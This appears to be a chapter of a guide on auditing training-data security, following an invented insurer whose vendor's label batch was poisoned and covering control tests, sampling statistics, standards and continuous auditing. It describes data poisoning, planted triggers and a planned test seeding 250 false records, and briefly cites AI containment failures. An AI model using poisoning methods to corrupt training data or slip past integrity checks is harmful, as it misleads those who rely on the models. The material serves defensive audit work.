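| Checks passed | Schema, duplicates, test overlap, fixed claims, backdoor scan; tool versions and report hashes | Automatic jobs |
| Failed check accepted | Vendor batch 10: "investigate" labels up 7 points, limit 5 | Chief risk officer |
| Approval | Two named reviewers, 2 March | Model registry |
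| Review and retention | Review by 1 September; keep for six years after retirement | Data team |

The entry for the 40,000 older notes needs to explain what the insurer considered, which "Legacy data, low risk" would not do. ETSI's guide gives a better example, in which a company adopts an undocumented fraud-detection model because it raises fewer false alarms than any alternative. The company records the comparison, scans and tests the model, and tries it first on low-risk cases under close monitoring.

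The insurer could explain its decision in the same way. Suppose the model sorts 82% of farm claims correctly when it trains on the older notes and 71% when it doesn't, because the newer notes contain few farm claims. The risk is that someone altered the older notes before the insurer acquired them, and nobody could trace who did it. Adjusters therefore relabeled a random sample of 400 without seeing the original labels. If 250 of the 40,000 notes had false labels, the sample would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one. The insurer also keeps the notes in their own group and sends every large farm claim to an adjuster. The head of claims accepts the remaining risk until 1 September and then has to decide again.

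The failed label check turned out to matter more. After the vendor's call on 13 April, the insurer adds a signed entry to record that it no longer trusts batch 10 and has withdrawn version 4. The investigators can see that this batch had already failed its label check and that the chief risk officer accepted it anyway, citing a hailstorm. Adjusters had relabeled 200 records from an old batch and 200 from batch 10, and had also found more suspicious claims in batch 10.

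With samples that small, the measured difference could easily have been wrong by up to seven percentage points, as much as the whole rise they were trying to explain. The storm may have caused only part of that rise, and the intruder's false labels may have caused the rest. The insurer can now require larger samples before anyone accepts a failed label check, and it can search the exception log for other batches it approved on equally weak evidence.

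## Auditing the environment and the data checks

Nobody at the insurer questioned the decision to accept batch 10 until the vendor called. An auditor might have questioned it in March, because in an audit someone who didn't build the pipeline compares what the insurer says it does with evidence of what happened.

### How an audit works

The auditor needs a requirement specific enough to test, such as "no training job can reach an address outside the approved list" rather than "training data is protected." The auditor then collects evidence, tests a sample of cases, repeats some of the checks and reports the exceptions, which are cases where the evidence doesn't meet the requirement. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes a similar sequence in ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems. Auditors working that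 way rely on interviews, observation and documents, and later check that the company fixed the problems they found.

A control can fail because it is badly designed or because people don't follow it. Reading the policy can reveal only bad design. To learn whether the control works, the auditor has to look at logs or, better, try to break the rule. A screenshot from the platform engineer is weak evidence because the engineer chose what to show and when. Settings that the auditor exports directly are stronger evidence.

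The table applies this to five of the insurer's controls.

| Control | Requirement | Evidence | Auditor's test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment separation | Non-public training data stays in exploration and training | Access lists, record of permission changes | Use a data scientist's account to try to open the full dataset; search the release environment for claim notes | The dataset opens, or a real note turns up |
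| Outbound traffic | Training jobs reach only approved destinations | Firewall rules, log of blocked connections | Run a harmless job that contacts an outside address | The connection succeeds, or nobody gets an alert |
| Dataset approval | A named person approves each source before use | Intake log, training logs | Pick datasets from the training logs and look for their approvals | No approval, or one dated after training |
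| Integrity check before training | A job stops if the data's hash differs from the signed one | Signed hashes, logs of stopped jobs | Change one label in a copy and submit the copy for training | The job trains on it |
| Poisoning analysis | Staff run the agreed filters and review what they flag | Filter reports, thresholds, quarantine log | Run the filters again on a stored batch, then on a copy with planted false records | Different results, missed records, or thousands of records released in an hour |

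The first requirement comes from ETSI's security standard, EN 304 223. The standard also requires developers to create an audit trail of dataset management, which supports the third row. The others are mostly the insurer's own rules, based on the NIST profile. This is acceptable if the insurer wrote them down before the audit, because an auditor can't fairly test a rule that nobody had agreed to.

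The last row is the hardest to audit. The auditor can confirm that the filters ran and count how many planted records they caught, but that count covers only known attacks. The auditor also needs enough technical knowledge to design the test. ETSI recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the company's AI systems.

An audit exception needs enough detail for someone to fix the problem. For example, an auditor could write that the connection test didn't run before three of the 40 sampled jobs, all between 9 and 12 June, after an engineer switched it off to repair a fault. This is more useful than "Outbound traffic control partly effective" because the head of the platform team then knows which jobs to examine and can require an end date whenever someone switches off a check.

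### What 60 approvals can prove

Suppose the insurer received 1,500 deliveries of data last year, counting each night's web pages as one delivery. An auditor picks 60 at random and finds a valid approval for every one. If 5% of all deliveries had lacked approval, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would have been:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%

If 5% of deliveries lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would have a less than 5% chance of containing no failures. An auditor who tests 60 deliveries and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of deliveries lack approval. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same limit (3 ÷ 60 = 5%). To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would have to test about 300 deliveries and find no failures.

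Even though all 60 deliveries passed, about 70 of the 1,500 could still lack approval. If the auditor had found one failure, the limit would have risen to nearly 8%. But the cause of the failure would matter more than the new limit, because someone who can bypass approval once can probably do it again.

The auditor should also sample datasets from the training logs, which record the hash of every dataset a job used, and trace each sampled dataset back to its approval. A sample from the approval log would miss any dataset that a data scientist copied straight into training.

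Even a perfect result on the approval test is no evidence that the approved data was clean. Batch 10 came from an approved source, and the chief risk officer had signed for its failed label check, so it would have passed even though it contained an intruder's false labels. The auditor would have had to test something else, such as whether staff had enough evidence to accept a failed check, and could then have found how weak the evidence for the hailstorm explanation was.

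To estimate how many labels are wrong, the auditor has to sample records instead of approvals. If adjusters relabel 60 random records and find no mistakes, fewer than 5% of the labels are probably wrong. But a dataset of a million records could still have nearly 50,000 wrong labels, far more than an attacker needs.

### Certificates, reports and legal duties

The insurer's customers or regulators may ask which standard the auditor used. The main standards differ in what proof a company receives for passing and in how specifically they cover training data.

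| Yardstick | What it leads to | Treatment of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certificate | Requires processes for quality, origin and preparation |
| SOC 2 | An accountant's report, not a certificate | Only the controls the company includes |
| EN 304 223 | Neither a certificate nor a legal duty by itself | Requires data checks and records of public sources |
| NIST's control overlays | Neither by themselves | Will adapt general security controls to AI |
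| EU AI Act, Articles 10, 11 and 15 | A legal duty for high-risk systems | Covers data quality, documentation and poisoning |
| Banks' model-risk guidance | Pressure from supervisors | Expects independent review of data and models |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and reviews a company uses to control its AI work. Under its data controls, a company documents how it acquires and selects data, sets quality requirements, records the data's origin and defines how to prepare it. The company can leave out a control if it gives a reason. A certification body then audits the system and can issue a certificate, usually for three years with yearly follow-up visits.

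The certificate applies to the management system within a stated scope, not to a particular model. A vendor might hold one that covers its customer-service chatbot but not its labeling work. The vendor also sets its own quality requirements, so it could hold a certificate while using a filter that catches very little poisoned data. The insurer should ask to see the scope and the list of controls the vendor left out.

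For a labeling vendor, a SOC 2 report may be more informative. An independent accounting firm writes it using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the vendor's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether those controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The security criteria always apply, but the vendor chooses whether to add others, such as confidentiality or processing integrity.

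No SOC 2 criterion specifically covers poisoned data, but a vendor's SOC 2 report can still help because it lists the tests and their exceptions. The intruder at the insurer's vendor used a labeler's account that had no second login factor, and a Type 2 report that tested labelers' logins might have listed this as an exception. The report also lists controls the vendor expects its customers to run. Many buyers skip this list, which may include steps as basic as telling the vendor when an employee with access leaves.

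EN 304 223 is more relevant to poisoning, but companies can't yet count on a settled method of assessment against it. The standard refers to a companion, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described the companion as still in development. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), an overview from May, mentions the standard's implementation guide and its mapping to the EU AI Act but not TS 104 216. Anyone who wants to require TS 104 216 in a contract should first check ETSI's catalog for a published version. Without one, two auditors could reasonably test the same provision in different ways.

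NIST's overlays are also unfinished. The project changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, after a presidential order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, documents issued earlier keep their old wording, so searches for them may need both names.

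The overlay for AI developers would be the most useful for a company that trains models. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it is meant to include the planned mapping between the control catalog and the NIST profile. In October, the project page still listed it as a proposed use case, with no draft. NIST's January plan was to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed.

In the meantime, the January outline for predictive AI lists candidate controls that an auditor can already look up in the catalog. They include partitioning systems, preventing data from leaving the network, recording provenance, and responding automatically when an integrity check fails. These closely match the first four rows of the insurer's audit table. For poisoning analysis, the closest candidate is input validation, a much more general control. The outline also assumes that an organization already has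 a full set of ordinary security controls, which a small company may not.

The EU AI Act's legal duties apply only to some systems. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires suitable data governance, including attention to where data comes from and how it is labeled and cleaned. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

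The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. For most of the listed uses, the provider can assess its own system without an outside auditor.

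The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for people in life and health insurance. A model that sorts car and home claims is therefore probably not high-risk, though a lawyer should confirm this for an insurer that operates in the EU. That could change if the insurer later used the model to help set health premiums.

Sector rules may apply sooner. In 2011 guidance, US banking supervisors called for "effective challenge" of models, critical review by informed people who are independent enough to influence the result. A bank should check which version its supervisor now uses. A bank that ignores such guidance can expect problems at its next examination, even though the guidance isn't a statute.

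A closer equivalent for US insurers is the model bulletin on AI that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted in December 2023. In states that have issued it, regulators expect insurers to keep a written AI program and may ask about the quality, integrity and origin of their data. The bulletin also encourages contracts that let an insurer audit its AI suppliers. It gives the invented insurer a better reason to keep good records than the EU Act does.

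### Continuous auditing

Yearly audits are too infrequent for a company that retrains its model every month, because it releases twelve new versions between audits. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. In January 2026 it published TS 104 008, a specification for continuous auditing.

The company first lists the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to its system. It then breaks each one into risks, requirements and metrics, and writes these in a file that software can read. For every metric, the file states the limit, how to measure it, how often, and how long to keep the evidence. The audit's users review and approve the file before the first measurement.

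After that, software does most of the auditing. During development, it can use training logs, model weights, data samples, code, settings and test results as evidence. Once the model is in use, the software can also use live inputs and outputs, error rates, security logs and incident reports. It compares each result with its limit and produces a report that links the result to the original requirement.

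Every new model triggers an assessment, and an unexpected event, such as a large change in the data or a security alert, can trigger one too. Between releases, the company sets a separate assessment schedule for each requirement. When the results meet their limits, ETSI requires the company or its outside assessor to issue a conformity status. If they don't, that status must be revoked or adjusted.

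ETSI gives two examples, both with invented companies:

| | Customer-support assistant | Sales forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Share of outputs and log entries that contain personal data | Population stability index (PSI) between training data and live data |
| Frequency | Weekly and at each release | Daily and at each release |
| Limit | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| Result | 0.3% | 0.27 |
| Status | Conformant | Temporarily non-conformant, with a fix due in eight days |

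Both examples show how much the result of a check depends on the limit. If the insurer used an assistant to summarize 100,000 claims a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300 summaries with exposed personal data, yet the system would pass. The PSI limit would be even less useful for the insurer's labels, because the suspicious vendor batch would have passed with a PSI of 0.038, less than a fifth of ETSI's example limit.

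In the second example, the invented company's plan to retrain its forecaster on recent data could also be dangerous. Retraining makes sense if customers' habits have changed. But if someone has been submitting false data, the model would learn from it, and the next measurement would look better because the training data and the live data would match again. The insurer should find out what caused a change before it lets an automatic process retrain a model.

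The specification also gives the audited company a lot of influence. The company chooses the scope, leads the work of turning requirements into metrics, and runs the measurements. If it assesses itself, it also awards the status. The specification requires independence in every case, but it is hard to see how a company can achieve this when it fills all the roles. The treatment of accepted risks is worse, because the assessment excludes any risk the company has accepted. An insurer could accept the risk of poisoned labels and still report full conformity.

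An outside assessor reduces these problems by reviewing the limits and asking which risks the company left out. A certification body could also connect its software to the company's evidence, an arrangement ETSI calls a "living certificate". The company would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for judging it correctly. The insurer could receive its labeling vendor's results automatically through the same kind of connection, so a failed check at the vendor would affect the insurer's status the same day.

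ETSI presents the method as a way to meet the aims of the EU AI Act but acknowledges that the Act doesn't require it. ETSI expects future European standards to call for continuous assessment. The insurer could start with a few measurements it already makes, such as failed hash checks, blocked connections and changes in each batch's label mix.

It could take other data measurements from the 18 quality metrics that ETSI published later in the year. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that tests of these metrics on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias. Both problems matter to an insurer, but finding them does not show whether the data contains a planted trigger.

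A human auditor is still necessary, because the software takes only the measurements someone has programmed. It would have recorded that the chief risk officer accepted batch 10, but a person would have had to ask whether the hailstorm was a good enough explanation.

### How common these practices are

In interviews for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020), 25 of 28 organizations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2023), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that organizations had more defenses in place if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. But a company may not notice a poisoned model, so waiting for a first attack is a poor way to decide when to start checking data.

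In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, based on just over 800 respondents, 64% said their organization had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. But the question was broad enough that a company could answer yes after sending a chatbot supplier a questionnaire, even if it had never examined a training dataset.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covered 600 organizations that had suffered a breach. Among those with policies for governing AI, only 34% regularly audited for AI tools that staff were using without permission. The figure shouldn't be applied to companies in general, because IBM sells security services and companies that have had a breach may be worse prepared than others. It also doesn't measure how many organizations check for poisoned data.

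Survey respondents may describe their company's policy instead of what its staff do. Published records avoid that problem but are less encouraging. Most of the public model records that Erfan and colleagues studied named no training dataset. Private companies may keep better records than they publish, but an outside auditor of most of those public models would have had nothing to compare the data with.

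### Whether audits improve security

Critics argue that audits mainly produce paperwork. The White House budget office took this view of software suppliers' security statements in 2026, when it withdrew the requirement to collect them. Staff who know an auditor will look for a document have a reason to produce it even if the work behind it is poor. The placeholder descriptions in public model records are an example.

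A company can also follow its approval procedure and still release malware. In October, an attacker used two stolen logins to satisfy LiteLLM's two-person release rule. An auditor who sampled releases and checked that each had two names would have passed the malicious one.

Supporters can point to the same incident. The attacker got in with a master key that LiteLLM had exposed in May and never revoked. An auditor had more than four months to ask for a list of exposed keys and try each one. The test would have taken minutes, and a working key would have been an obvious exception. Anthropic's containment failures support a similar argument, because nobody had tested whether the environments were closed.

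Audits are more useful when they test controls directly, for example by trying an old key or an outside connection, because the result doesn't depend on how well anyone filled in a form. Confirming only that a policy exists will mostly encourage people to write policies. Audits are less useful against poisoning than against weak access controls, because no known test reliably finds an unknown trigger. There are also too few known cases of poisoning to compare audited companies with others, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

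Buyers have trouble judging the quality of an audit, because a careless audit and a careful one can both end in a clean report. The company being audited also usually pays the auditor, and may prefer one who is less demanding. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses the challenges of building a trustworthy UK market for outside AI auditors and ways to support its quality.

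The insurer can get more for its money by specifying the tests in the contract. If it buys ten days of an auditor's time, it might allow two for reviewing documents and eight for trying to break the controls. It should also ask for the results of every test, including those the controls passed, so that next year's auditor can repeat them.

The auditor could run one of those tests unannounced. With the head of claims' permission, the auditor would insert 250 false records about an invented repair shop into a copy of a vendor delivery and send it through intake. The training system would block that copy by its hash, so no model could learn from it. If staff approve the delivery, the insurer can review the checks that the records passed and decide which checks to change.
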